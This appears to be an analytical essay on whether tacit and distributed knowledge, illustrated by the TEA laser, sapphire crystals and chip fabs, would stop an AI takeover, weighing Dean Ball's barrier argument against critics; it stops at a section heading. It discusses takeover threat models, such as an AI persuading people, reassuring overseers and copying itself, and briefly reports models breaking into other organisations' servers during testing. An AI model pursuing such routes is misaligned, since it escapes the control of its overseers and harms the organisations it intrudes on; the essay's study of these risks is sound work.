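# Whether tacit and distributed knowledge protects against AI-enabled catastrophe

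## What tacit and distributed knowledge are

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person or group uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Distributed knowledge is divided among many people, so that the group can do what no member could explain alone. Know-how, the practical ability to make something work, is usually partly written down and partly tacit, and in large organisations it is also distributed. These ideas come from philosophy, sociology and economics, and are now used in a debate about artificial intelligence. Some writers hold that even a very intelligent AI system could not cause a global catastrophe, because intelligence alone does not supply the know-how on which factories, laboratories and weapons programmes depend. Others reply that only humans find such knowledge hard to gather and pass on, or that an AI system could do enormous harm without it.

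### The TEA laser

The best-known evidence that written instructions can be insufficient comes from a study of a laser. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser, which it had kept classified since first operating it in 1968. A gas laser needs an even electrical discharge through its gas. Higher gas pressure gives more power but also makes the discharge likely to collapse into an arc. The Canadian design avoided arcs by sending the current across the laser's axis in pulses too short for an arc to build up. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

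In the summer of 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins located seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he had spoken to had succeeded using only written sources, including preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that got a laser working had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had exchanged staff with it. Many attempts still failed after a visit and led to further visits and calls. The contact also had to be the right person. Collins twice heard of attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

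The missing detail was the length of a wire, as Collins explained decades later in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). A large capacitor, which stores electric charge and releases it in a burst, feeds the laser's top electrode through this wire. A long wire has a high inductance, so it opposes sudden changes in current, and with too much inductance the laser does not work. A circuit diagram shows the wire as a line but does not give its length. Physicists who worked from the diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Those who had spent time with a working laser built a complicated metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

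Other gaps in the instructions led people to take too much care. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

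The study does not show that words could never have been enough to build the device. Collins allowed that a laboratory might reinvent it without reading anything, and one British and one French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. He also said that his case probably suited his thesis unusually well, because the field was new and few of its skills had become part of a physicist's training. Some of the missing knowledge was not tacit in any deep sense. Collins judged that the early articles were meant to claim priority and do little else, and some scientists told him that those articles would have misled a builder more than helped. Some hosts answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In the 2021 interview, Collins remembered the information in the journals as very good, which is hard to reconcile with his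 earlier account.

### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. Collins had never heard of it when he wrote up the laser study, and a referee told him that tacit knowledge was what he was writing about. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi began "from the fact that we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a familiar face among thousands but cannot say how. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi noted that the British police kept a file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but that even this likeness could serve only as one clue among others.

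His explanation was that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on the parts without focusing on them. A batsman watches the ball, and if he looks at the bat he misplays the stroke. A cyclist relies on a pattern of small muscular movements, and he can keep cycling even if his theory of them is entirely wrong. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they learn to recognise it at the bedside, under a teacher.

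"Cannot tell" is weaker here than it sounds. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill. But he argued that the cyclist knew how to ride before anyone had done the study, and that a pupil given a list of movements must still discover the knack of combining them. According to a formula he supplied, a rider stays upright by steering a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*α*, where *v* is the speed and *α* the angle of imbalance. No human rides by calculating this, but Collins remarked that a robot with much faster reactions might. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (Thornton, 2013) quotes and criticises this remark.

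Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what prevents people from writing it down.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't, whether out of habit, for secrecy, or because spelling everything out would take too much effort. For example, the owner of an old house knows that the front door unlocks only if you pull the handle while turning the key, but forgets to tell a guest. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins calls such cases "mismatched saliences", where the person who knows doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear.

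Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge the body gains through training, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of ordinary speech, belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Cycling through city traffic requires it because the rider has to know what a driver's wave means and which rules people in that city actually follow.

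Collins thinks relational knowledge is easy to put into words, at least a bit at a time, and somatic knowledge can be explained in principle. He thinks collective knowledge cannot be put into words "as far as we can foresee", though he says this is not a prophecy. The philosopher Stephen Turner disputes the collective category in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*. He thinks a social account of how people come to understand one another is explanation enough, without supposing that a collective holds anything. Most real skills mix the kinds. On Collins's analysis, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable depends on a community's standards.

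Collins now classes much of what the laser builders knew as relational. The most famous example of tacit knowledge in the literature therefore concerns something one sentence could have conveyed, that the lead must be kept short. But until somebody wrote that down, it was as hard to learn from a distance as any other tacit knowledge.

Thornton doubts that the early builders' use of short leads reflected any knowledge, tacit or otherwise. Some copied the short leads without realising that the length mattered, and if nobody was aware of the requirement, it is odd to say that anybody knew it. The objection is fair but changes little in practice, because laboratories got the benefit by copying the apparatus and not by reading the articles. It does suggest that copying the experts' equipment would sometimes have worked when questioning them would not.

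### Knowledge scattered among many people

A different difficulty arises when each piece of knowledge is easy to state but nobody has all the pieces. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account during a dispute over whether a central authority could plan an economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no one mind has all the facts needed to find the best use of resources, because they exist as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" among all the members of a society. He granted that if one mind did have them all, finding the best use would be a matter of pure logic.

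Hayek was concerned with "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a machine is partly idle or that a warehouse has surplus stock. A shipper who earns a living by filling the empty holds of tramp steamers relies on this kind of knowledge. Hayek distinguished it from scientific knowledge, the best of which he was willing to suppose a panel of well-chosen experts could command. He thought that knowing such circumstances was as useful to society as knowing a better technique, and that the people who have this knowledge can use it only if they make the decision or cooperate in it.

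The relevant facts also keep changing, so a planner cannot collect them once and draw up a lasting plan. Managers struggle constantly to stop costs from rising, and when one supplier fails to deliver, another steps in. Statistics are a poor substitute for local knowledge because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in place and quality, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who can use prices to learn about what he cannot see. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises and users economise, most of them without learning the reason.

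This argument applies even to knowledge that is easy to express. The shipper could describe the empty hold, but by the time a central office had gathered a million such reports, many of them would be out of date. Hayek even called it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could reach the solution that the market reaches. Large firms face the same obstacle on a smaller scale, mostly without prices to ease it. One engineer knows how a particular machine behaves after cleaning, a buyer knows which suppliers' chemicals vary from batch to batch, and neither knows what the other knows.

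### Four properties that the debate runs together

In arguments about AI, people often call any knowledge "tacit" if an outsider would find it hard to get. Used this way, the word covers four different properties, each of which creates a different problem for an outsider.

| Property | An example | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten | The trick of the front door, which the owner would gladly explain | The right question, or a chance to watch |
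| Impossible to write | Balance on a bicycle, so far as a human learner is concerned | Practice, usually beside someone who has the skill |
| Deliberately secret | A formula on one sheet of paper in a company safe | Permission, a talkative employee or a theft |
| Divided among many people | The timetables of every bus company in the world, all of them printed and public | A way of collecting the pieces, repeated as often as they change |

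Knowledge that is impossible to write down is also unwritten, but otherwise each property can occur without the others. The formula in the safe is secret, but it is written down and one person can know all of it. It is also secret only to outsiders, since the company's own chemists can read it whenever they like. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that for Collins a secret is tacit only in relation to specific circumstances and relationships.

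In practice the properties overlap. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes a second case in which they did. For about twenty years, physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, keep vibrating for an exceptionally long time. Western laboratories could not match their figures until June 1999, when a group in Glasgow did so after a Russian colleague had spent two separate weeks in their laboratory. The measurement depends on hanging the crystal in a loop of thread that drains away as little energy as possible. The Russian used very fine silk, which he greased with lard or by drawing it behind his ear. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, too little made the thread stick, and there were no words for the right amount. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that some people's skin was too dry for it.

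Part of this was already in print. The Moscow group's book mentioned pork fat, and a drawing in it showed the crystal on a very short thread. The short thread mattered, but a reader could easily have taken the drawing as schematic. Collins attributes only "at least some of the delay" to tacit knowledge. The Cold War had left few ties between the two scientific communities, and some in the West doubted the results. Secrecy may also have contributed, since the Russians hinted that their crystals might have had a military origin and did not clarify this.

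### Why small corrections matter in a chip factory

A chip factory, or fab, starts with discs of very pure silicon, called wafers, and builds many chips on each wafer at once, layer by layer. For a typical layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto the coating, wash part of the coating away and etch the film underneath. Other steps implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, polish the surface flat, clean it or measure the result. An advanced chip needs over 1,000 such steps, which take months. Engineers then test the chips, and the share that work is called the yield. Foundries are companies that make chips to other firms' designs. The largest is TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company). The policy writer Dean Ball uses it as an example when he argues that know-how is a barrier.

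With so many steps, tiny differences in reliability compound. Suppose that a chip goes through 1,000 steps, that each step succeeds with the same probability *p* independently of the others, and that a single failure ruins the chip. The yield is then *p* multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

yield = *p*^1000

If making a chip takes 1,000 steps and each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 37% of the chips work. At 99.99%, about 90% do. Somebody watching a single step would be unlikely to notice that failures had dropped from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

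A few weak steps can lower the yield by a similar amount. If 990 of 1,000 steps succeed 99.99% of the time and the other ten only 95%, the yield is about 54%. An engineer who makes those ten as reliable as the rest raises it to 90%. The fix might be as small as letting one machine run empty for a few minutes after cleaning, and the workers on that shift might do it for years without anyone writing it down.

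This model is simplified. In a real fab, the steps differ in difficulty, defects cluster, and one fault can spoil many wafers together. Engineers can also redo some steps, and companies can sell a chip with a defective part switched off. The arithmetic shows that small errors compound over a long process, but not that knowledge of how to correct them has to remain in people's heads. Fabs measure their wafers and machines throughout production, so at least some of what an experienced engineer notices must also appear in the data.

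### The catastrophes at issue

The dispute concerns AI takeover, human extinction, and mass-casualty attacks by small groups. In a takeover, an AI system, or a small group using one, gains lasting control against everyone else's will. Extinction might follow a takeover or happen without one. A mass-casualty attack, for instance with a biological weapon built with AI help, could kill very large numbers of people but leave governments and industry in place. Discussions of takeover often assume a superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but a small group might need only a much less capable system to carry out a mass-casualty attack.

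Catastrophes also differ in how much know-how they require and how long it has to last. An attack has to work only once, but an AI system that meant to keep control permanently would have to keep power stations and chip factories running for years, or find substitutes for them, with or without the cooperation of the people who run them now.

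## The case that know-how is a barrier

The barrier view is that tacit and distributed knowledge would stop, or very probably stop, an AI-enabled catastrophe. Dean Ball gives a full recent statement of it in *2023*, a March 2026 essay named after the year he worked out the ideas. Ball was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and is now a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He opposes pauses and bans on AI development. He wrote the essay partly to explain why he doubts that a misaligned AI, one that does not reliably keep to the values its makers intended, could wipe out or enslave humanity.

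### Intelligence and knowledge

Ball's main opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone. Ball cites two of Yudkowsky's claims. One is that a sufficiently intelligent system could infer the theory of relativity from a few still frames of a falling apple. The other is that it might design a strand of genetic material from which to build up molecular machines, and then use the machines to take over the world. Ball thinks such claims treat intelligence as though it supplied everything else. His argument has five steps:

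1. Intelligence is the ability to extract patterns from data. One mind is more intelligent than another if it finds patterns that fit the data better, or finds them faster or from less data.
2. Intelligence is not knowledge. Most interesting facts about the world do not follow from first principles, so even an extremely intelligent mind has to learn them by observation or experiment.
3. A company such as TSMC has knowledge that outsiders have never observed. Some of it is secret. Some cannot be written down, and the employees hold it only collectively.
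4. Taking over the world requires hidden knowledge of this sort.
5. Therefore no amount of intelligence is enough, on its own, for a takeover.

This argument doesn't assume that AI systems are stupid. Ball notes that language models need trillions of lines of code to become competent programmers, far more than people need, but he sees no law of nature that makes human learning efficiency the upper limit.

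To separate intelligence from knowledge, Ball imagines Aristotle raising a newborn in ancient Greece who is certain to grow up with an IQ of 300, 500 or even 1,000. Ball strongly doubts that the child would invent all of modern science within a few decades, but says Yudkowsky believes it would. He adds that he would beat Aristotle in a standardised test in biology or physics, even though Aristotle was surely more intelligent.

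The example is good support for the claim that intelligence is not knowledge, but the child is a poor stand-in for an AI system. The child works alone, without a microscope or a modern library, whereas an AI system starts with a large share of everything people have published. The child also wouldn't need modern science to gain power. Aristotle's pupil Alexander the Great conquered an empire from Greece to India without it, although he inherited a kingdom and an army.

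Ball says that Taiwanese law forbids publishing some of TSMC's information, and he presents his point about collective knowledge as a restatement of Hayek's argument. But he conflates secrecy with collective skill, which would be harder to steal than a file of secret information.

Ball's conclusion also does not follow from his premises. If intelligence is not knowledge, a new AI system will lack TSMC's know-how at first, but it might still learn it, as TSMC's engineers did. To rule out a takeover, Ball needs the further claim that an AI could not gain the knowledge it needed, or could not gain it before people stopped it. He says only that TSMC's knowledge "cannot be replicated so easily". He also does not say which know-how a takeover would require, or why the people who have it now could not keep using it for whoever took over.

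### Four obstacles and their arithmetic

Ball doesn't rest his case on hidden knowledge alone. He says a takeover would involve too many steps of four kinds:

- steps that need capital;
- steps that involve complex systems, such as economies and ecosystems, which he thinks even a superintelligence would find hard to predict;
- steps that need esoteric or deliberately hidden knowledge;
- steps that run into procedures with human oversight built in.

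He contends that an AI that tried to take over would fail even if no developer or government had put any AI-specific safeguards in its way. His confidence comes from the four obstacles combined, and he does not claim that any one would be enough.

The four obstacles together can be much stronger than any one of them, depending on how they are related. If they are independent, so that getting past one makes an AI no more likely to get past the next, the chance of getting past all four is the product of the separate chances. The invented figures below show how much the combined chance depends on this assumption.

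| Assumption | Chance that a takeover succeeds |
|---|---|
| An AI overcomes each of four independent obstacles half the time | about 6% |
| An AI overcomes each obstacle half the time, but one underlying ability decides all four | 50% |
| Half of all AI systems overcome each obstacle 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time | about 33% |
| AI systems make ten independent attempts, each with a 6.25% chance | about 48% for at least one success |
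| An AI overcomes each of four independent obstacles one time in ten | 0.01% |

In the first three rows, each obstacle on its own stops half of all attempts. The chance of a takeover still varies from 6% to 50%, because in the second and third rows an AI that gets past one obstacle is more likely to get past the others.

Ball's four obstacles seem to share a cause. An AI system that was very good at persuading people could raise money, get engineers to talk and reassure whoever was supposed to be checking its work. The money would then help with the other obstacles. Some of Ball's critics add that capital and complex systems are odd choices for a barrier, since companies build AI systems to earn revenue and already use them to make predictions about complex systems. But success against one obstacle might make another harder. An AI that amassed a fortune would attract auditors, tax authorities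 and rivals, and the chance could then be lower than 6%.

The 48% figure for repeated attempts is also doubtful, because it holds only if defenders learn nothing from a failure. A failed takeover would probably lead governments to shut down similar systems. If the same weakness caused every failure, ten attempts would give the AI little more chance of success than one. Attempts that nobody noticed would be more dangerous, because the AI would lose little by failing and the defences would stay the same.

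### The debate with Max Tegmark

The 0.01% in the last row is Ball's own estimate, given in a late-2025 debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The institute had just called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public supports it. In the debate, published as Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Ball put the chance that AI systems take control of the world and kill large numbers of people at "0.01% or something like that". If the four obstacles were independent and equally strong, each would have to stop nine attempts in ten to produce this figure. If a single ability determined whether AI systems overcame all four, they would have to lack that ability 9,999 times in 10,000, and having four obstacles instead of one would add no protection.

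Tegmark put the chance of humans losing control at over 90% if companies remained free to launch a superintelligence without meeting any safety standard. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The three men estimated different events, but the differences in wording are too small to explain such a wide range.

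Ball and Tegmark were also estimating different things. Tegmark cited a calculation he had made with MIT students about recursive scalable oversight, a popular proposal for controlling superintelligence in which weaker AI systems help people supervise stronger ones. He said the proposal failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. This is a reason to think people would lose control of the system, which is compatible with Ball's argument. Ball claims that a misaligned system would fail even if nobody had restrained it, and the calculation does not bear on that.

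The two also disagreed about self-improvement. Ball pointed out that people use iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and that no such loop has ever run out of control. Tegmark replied that people had always been part of those loops and had kept them slow. He described a superintelligence whose robots were better than humans at every job, including research, mining and building robot factories. Such a system would already have the know-how that Ball thinks it would lack. In his closing statement, Ball complained that debates about AI doom usually involve somebody assuming their conclusion. Tegmark's argument is somewhat open to that complaint, but so is Ball's if he assumes that a superintelligence would lack the practical skills Tegmark includes in the definition.

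### What Ball concedes, and whether he has moved

Ball accepts much of what his opponents believe. He strongly suspects that within a decade people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, by his own definition of intelligence. He also says he would support banning AI development if he thought an AI could go from today's knowledge of molecular engineering to complete mastery almost overnight. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is largely about how fast intelligence can produce working technology.

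Ball also thinks that malicious people will use AI to cause deaths, and that some of the resulting disasters "might very well be catastrophic". In September 2025 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that liability law could not deal with a terrorist who starts a pandemic. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, quotes him as calling AI-assisted bioweapon research "a real threat model, obviously". His argument is meant to cover takeover and extinction by a rogue AI, but not mass-casualty attacks by people.

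In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen thinks that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and wrongly conclude that existential risk is low, when the more basic danger is that powerful AI will make destructive technologies easier to create. Ball takes misuse seriously, but he calls existential risk from AI "highly unlikely" based on an argument about AI systems acting for themselves. For that conclusion to hold, the four obstacles would also have to stop a small group from using AI to build something capable of causing human extinction. Such a group might already have the money, laboratory skills and legal standing that a rogue AI would have to acquire.

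Ball's recorded statements show less change in his views than some commenters on the essay describe. They say he went from ruling extinction out to calling it highly unlikely, and then to treating alignment as more important. But in the 80,000 Hours interview he already said the odds of a model going rogue were low but not zero, and he repeated in the debate with Tegmark that an honest person could not say zero. By then he had also accepted the danger of catastrophic misuse.

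Ball made a stronger claim against AI takeover in the essay than he had in the interview. In the interview, he said that there were problems "intelligence alone doesn't solve" and that connecting AI to the physical world would take considerable time. But when Wiblin asked why he rejected the story of a rogue superintelligence, he answered mainly in terms of incentives. He thought an AI that wanted power would do better to create economic value than to fight, because businesses have been the most successful conquerors of the modern era. In the essay, he said that an AI that did try to take over would fail.

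There is less evidence from after the essay. The commenters quote Ball as saying that alignment may become more central for him again, depending on how well it works in widely deployed systems that are smarter than humans. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter, described him in November 2026 as "against handing off the future to AIs". That is a view about what people should do, and Ball could hold it whatever he thinks the risk is. His think tank renamed its AI programme "Super Intelligence Policy" the same month, but his colleague Hammond wrote the announcement, *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*. None of this shows that Ball has withdrawn the barrier argument or replaced the 0.01% figure.

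### Lee, Weyl and Hanson

The journalist Timothy B. Lee made a similar case in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI in November 2023. Ball's *Biography* notes that he and Lee host a podcast together, so they may not have reached their views independently.

Lee began with chess, where computers left humans far behind. Chess has simple rules and players can see the whole board, so better algorithms and more computing power always help. Inventing a technology or running an organisation depends at least as much on knowledge. Computing power can be applied to any problem, but knowledge cannot. Expertise in French literature, for example, does not help anyone design a rocket. Lee therefore expected rocket companies to have the best AI for designing rockets and chip companies the best AI for designing chips. Armies and arms manufacturers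 would be unlikely to share what they know with a rogue AI trying to build a robot army. The result would be many AI systems with different strengths, none able to take over.

Lee could accept what he called the weak superintelligence thesis, that AI will eventually outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks. He rejected the strong thesis, that a single system will master many tasks so rapidly that it can take over the world. So his argument is about how power will be divided, and it depends on organisations not pooling their knowledge. It weakens if rocket companies, chip companies and armies all give their private data to the same few general-purpose models.

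One of his predictions now looks wrong. He suspected that on many tasks AI would level off at around human performance, and he compared an AI system to a physics student who has reached the frontier of her subject after 20 textbooks and would gain little from another 180. By November 2026, Hammond was writing that leading models could take an afternoon to make mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Even if this is exaggerated, AI systems have gone beyond their textbooks in mathematics. The failure does not carry over directly to chip-making, because mathematics resembles chess in the way that mattered to Lee, in that a proof can be checked without access to a company's machines or staff.

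Lee also argued that inventions need years of trial and error with a lot of human help, and that people will not help unless they understand what they are doing and why. He raised the trial-and-error problem with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* he was criticising. Bostrom acknowledged the difficulty but thought a more intelligent designer could choose structures that tolerate uncertainty, much as Lego bricks click into place without careful measurement. Such designs might reduce the know-how a new technology requires, but neither man offered a test of how much.

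The economist Glen Weyl says superintelligence already exists in markets, democracies, corporations and religious communities. The Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here* (2025) presents this as a view of what intelligence is and makes no claim about takeover. Weyl's view still helps the case for a barrier, because an AI that outperformed any single engineer would face organisations that know more than any engineer does. But Weyl also thinks collective intelligence is fragile, because people can act together only if they know what others believe. He cites research on Chinese propagandists who flood social media with distraction to prevent this. An attacker could damage a society's collective knowledge in this way without acquiring it.

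Robin Hanson, another economist, made an older version of the argument when he debated Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson thought that progress consists mostly of many small innovations made in many places, and that projects gain by trading with and copying one another. If Hanson is right, no single AI is likely to get far enough ahead of its competitors to dominate them.

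### Objections and replies

Hanson's argument is about how fast change happens and how widely it is spread. Critics of Ball object that he uses a similar argument as if it showed that the danger will never arrive. If innovation is spread over many firms, many firms may have powerful AI systems after 20 years instead of one firm after two, and some of those systems may be misaligned or cooperate with each other.

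Ball answers that slow change gives people time to correct mistakes. He thinks developers will "muddle through" alignment, improving it bit by bit, and he rejects Yudkowsky's view that they must get it right on the first try. But delay helps only if human oversight lasts, and Ball himself describes how it might weaken. He imagines a future version of Anthropic's Claude, "Claude 10", so embedded in American infrastructure and large organisations that it is hard to picture life without it. Anthropic then has to train Claude 11, whose training data will show that humans depend on its predecessor and are less intelligent than it is. Ball says nobody knows how much harder alignment would be then. His fourth obstacle would presumably be weaker too, since people cannot easily overrule a system they depend on too much to switch off.

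Oversight has already failed on a smaller scale. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing, and OpenAI disclosed that its system had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) reports these cases alongside the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. Breaking into a company's servers is far less serious than taking over the world, but these failures happened at companies that were testing the systems, where one would expect relatively close supervision.

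Another objection is that Ball's reasoning would also suggest that humans could not cause human extinction, since human groups also need capital, face unpredictable systems, lack hidden knowledge and run into other people's oversight. Ball could accept this, since nobody has caused human extinction yet. But the states that built nuclear arsenals overcame all these obstacles and came uncomfortably close to having the means. Tegmark cited calculations that a nuclear war with Russia could, at worst, kill about 99% of Americans, many through starvation.

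They did so with huge budgets and very large workforces, which a rogue AI could not openly command. On this reply, the real barrier is human cooperation, which may be easier to obtain than Lee supposed. Most of the workers who enriched uranium for the first atomic bombs, for example, did not know what it was for.

The most common objection is that an AI would only have to be better than its human opponents, not omnipotent. Ball begins by attacking the idea that superintelligence could "do anything". His example of the limits of intelligence is predicting exactly where rivers and lakes will form on a dry planet, which no human could do either. A commenter on Ball's essay pointed out that a takeover does not require such foresight. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025, the AI systems win through ordinary politics, industrial expansion and biological weapons. The objection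 weakens Ball's examples more than his four obstacles, because an AI that was merely better than humans would still need money and information, and people would still be watching it.

The same reader conceded to Ball that a takeover is unlikely if AI systems cannot do every economically relevant job, because they could not keep themselves going afterwards. Those jobs include building new extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. But humans build these machines without being omniscient, so Ball must believe that AI progress will stop short of what human organisations already do. Ball says he is sceptical that AI will "automate the economy" and displace most human labour, but he does not say which jobs will remain out of reach, or why.

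His best reply is that no one person builds a lithography machine. Thousands of people in many companies do it together, so an AI could be better than each of them at extracting patterns from data and still lack their collective knowledge. If superintelligence means outperforming humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and running a chip factory is one of those tasks, then a superintelligence has the know-how by definition. Under Ball's definition of intelligence, it may start without the know-how, and the dispute is then about how long it would take to learn it.

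## The case that the barrier is a human limit

The human-limits view is that tacit and distributed knowledge is hard to gather and pass on only because human minds are limited. People cannot inspect their own skills or copy them into another person's head. They talk slowly, each of them can hold only a small part of what a large organisation knows, and they eventually leave or die. The evidence from the TEA laser and the sapphire crystals comes entirely from people with these limits, so it may be a poor guide to how an AI system would fare.

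People who hold this view can accept Ball's point that intelligence is not knowledge. They claim that an AI system could learn what TSMC's engineers know, then store, combine and reproduce that knowledge in ways that no company of humans can.

### Skills that nobody can explain

A cyclist cannot say how he keeps his balance, so he cannot teach cycling by letter. The same limit long restricted what computers could do. A conventional program follows steps written by a programmer, so the programmer must first understand the whole task. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the labour economist David Autor (2014) called this difficulty "Polanyi's paradox". Computers took over multiplication, payrolls and alphabetical lists because people could state the rules. They made much less progress with organising a closet or developing a hypothesis, which take judgement and common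 sense that people understand only tacitly.

Autor also described a way around this problem, which was to build machines that infer the unstated rules from human examples. In 2014 he thought the remaining challenges were immense. Language models have since learned to write fluent prose this way, though no programmer could have written out the rules for it.

A neural network, the type of program behind these models, contains billions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly compares the network's output with examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes the rules that result, and developers can recover only fragments of them by examining the weights. By Polanyi's standard, the network's skill is tacit. But the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has it can copy the skill exactly to a thousand machines without anyone having to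 put it into words.

The best argument for the human-limits view is that neural networks can pass on a skill quickly even if nobody can explain it. In humans, skills that nobody can explain are also slow to pass on, so people who study know-how have had little reason to treat these as separate facts. The argument doesn't require AI systems to be better than people at explaining themselves.

Suppose a robot run by a neural network had built the TEA laser, and had learned to keep the lead short without anyone noticing that the length mattered. A second laboratory with the same robot could load the same weights and get the same short lead. The weights might not work in a different robot, because the skill could depend on the first robot's cameras and grippers. Copying the weights exactly would also copy every bad habit the first robot had learned.

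Some people deny that a machine could acquire tacit knowledge at all. Readers of an essay on the Cosmos Institute's blog argued about whether AI agents could "soak up" such knowledge by taking part in markets. One said they could not, because knowledge that nobody can articulate cannot become data for a computer. Another replied that human brains evidently capture it, and that if tacit knowledge means something that nothing can capture, it may not exist. The second reader's argument is stronger. An apprentice learns from what he sees, hears and touches, and cameras and sensors can record much of that even when the master cannot put it into words. Whether the recordings contain enough to learn from has to be tested by experiment rather than settled by the definition of "tacit".

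### How much a workforce could say

Slow speech explains why a newcomer needs months beside an expert even when the expert is willing to explain everything. Coupé and colleagues (2019) compared 17 languages and found that speakers convey about 39 bits of information a second on average, where one bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose that an employee works 2,000 hours a year and talks without a pause through all of them for ten years:

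10 years × 2,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 39 bits ≈ 2.8 billion bits ≈ 0.35 gigabytes

If 80,000 employees, roughly TSMC's workforce, did the same, the total would be about 28 terabytes. Plain-text transcripts would take perhaps three times as much space. Either amount fits on a few large hard drives, but one person would need 800,000 working years to listen to it all.

Storage is therefore no obstacle to recording anything people can say, but the calculation leaves out what they never mention. An engineer who lets a machine run empty after cleaning, out of habit, might talk for ten years without mentioning it. The machine's logs might show the habit, but only if somebody recorded and kept them.

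An AI system can also take in what the engineers say much faster, because it can hold 80,000 conversations at once. But each engineer still talks at 39 bits a second, however fast the AI is, and the calculation also assumes that the engineers are willing to talk.

### Copying and merging trained workers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel emphasizes one human limit above the others, which is that people cannot copy a skill from one person to another. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), written with help from Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AI systems that can do basically anything a human can. Google could then run a million copies of its best software engineers, with their judgement and tacit knowledge intact. Because the company would pay for the training once and spread the cost over every copy, it could afford to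 train each worker far more deeply than any human.

Patel also proposes copying whole teams, which bears directly on Ball's point about collective knowledge. Copying every member of an AI team would preserve the knowledge that a copy of one engineer would miss, along with the team's habits of working together, and nobody would need to understand how the parts fit. Patel borrows a question from the writer Gwern Branwen, who asked why excellent corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer is that corporations consist of people, who cannot be replicated like DNA.

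Patel's second step, merging, is more speculative. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, learns about his company from filtered reports and meetings. Patel imagines a "mega-Sundar", a central AI that sends out specialised copies of itself and absorbs what they learn. The copies might send back summaries, exchange the numbers that neural networks use internally, or have their lessons written directly into the central AI's weights. Patel expects almost no miscommunication.

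Developers copy model weights every day, but merging the weights of two copies is much harder. Copies that learn different jobs may change many of the same weights, and combining the changes can damage both skills. Sharing summaries of what each copy learned avoids this problem but loses detail, as human reports do. Patel suggests in a footnote that AI firms might choose to limit communication to short messages, because having to compress information turns it into usable insight. He says he is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work.

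Copying also adds labour. In *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a reply to Ball, the blogger Alon replaces Aristotle's brilliant child with an alien mind in a data centre that holds much of humanity's accumulated knowledge. The rest of the world stands still while the mind makes copies of itself. Ten thousand copies, each thinking ten times as fast as a human, would do 100,000 days (about 274 years) of human work in one day.

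The alien is a better stand-in for an AI system than the child, since it starts with a library. But its 274 years of labour do not amount to 274 years of progress, because each copy has had only ten days to think, and adding workers does little for problems whose steps must be done in order. If the rest of the world is standing still, the chip factory is too, so the copies can find patterns in what people have already recorded but cannot ask an engineer a question or process a wafer.

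### How much one mind can hold

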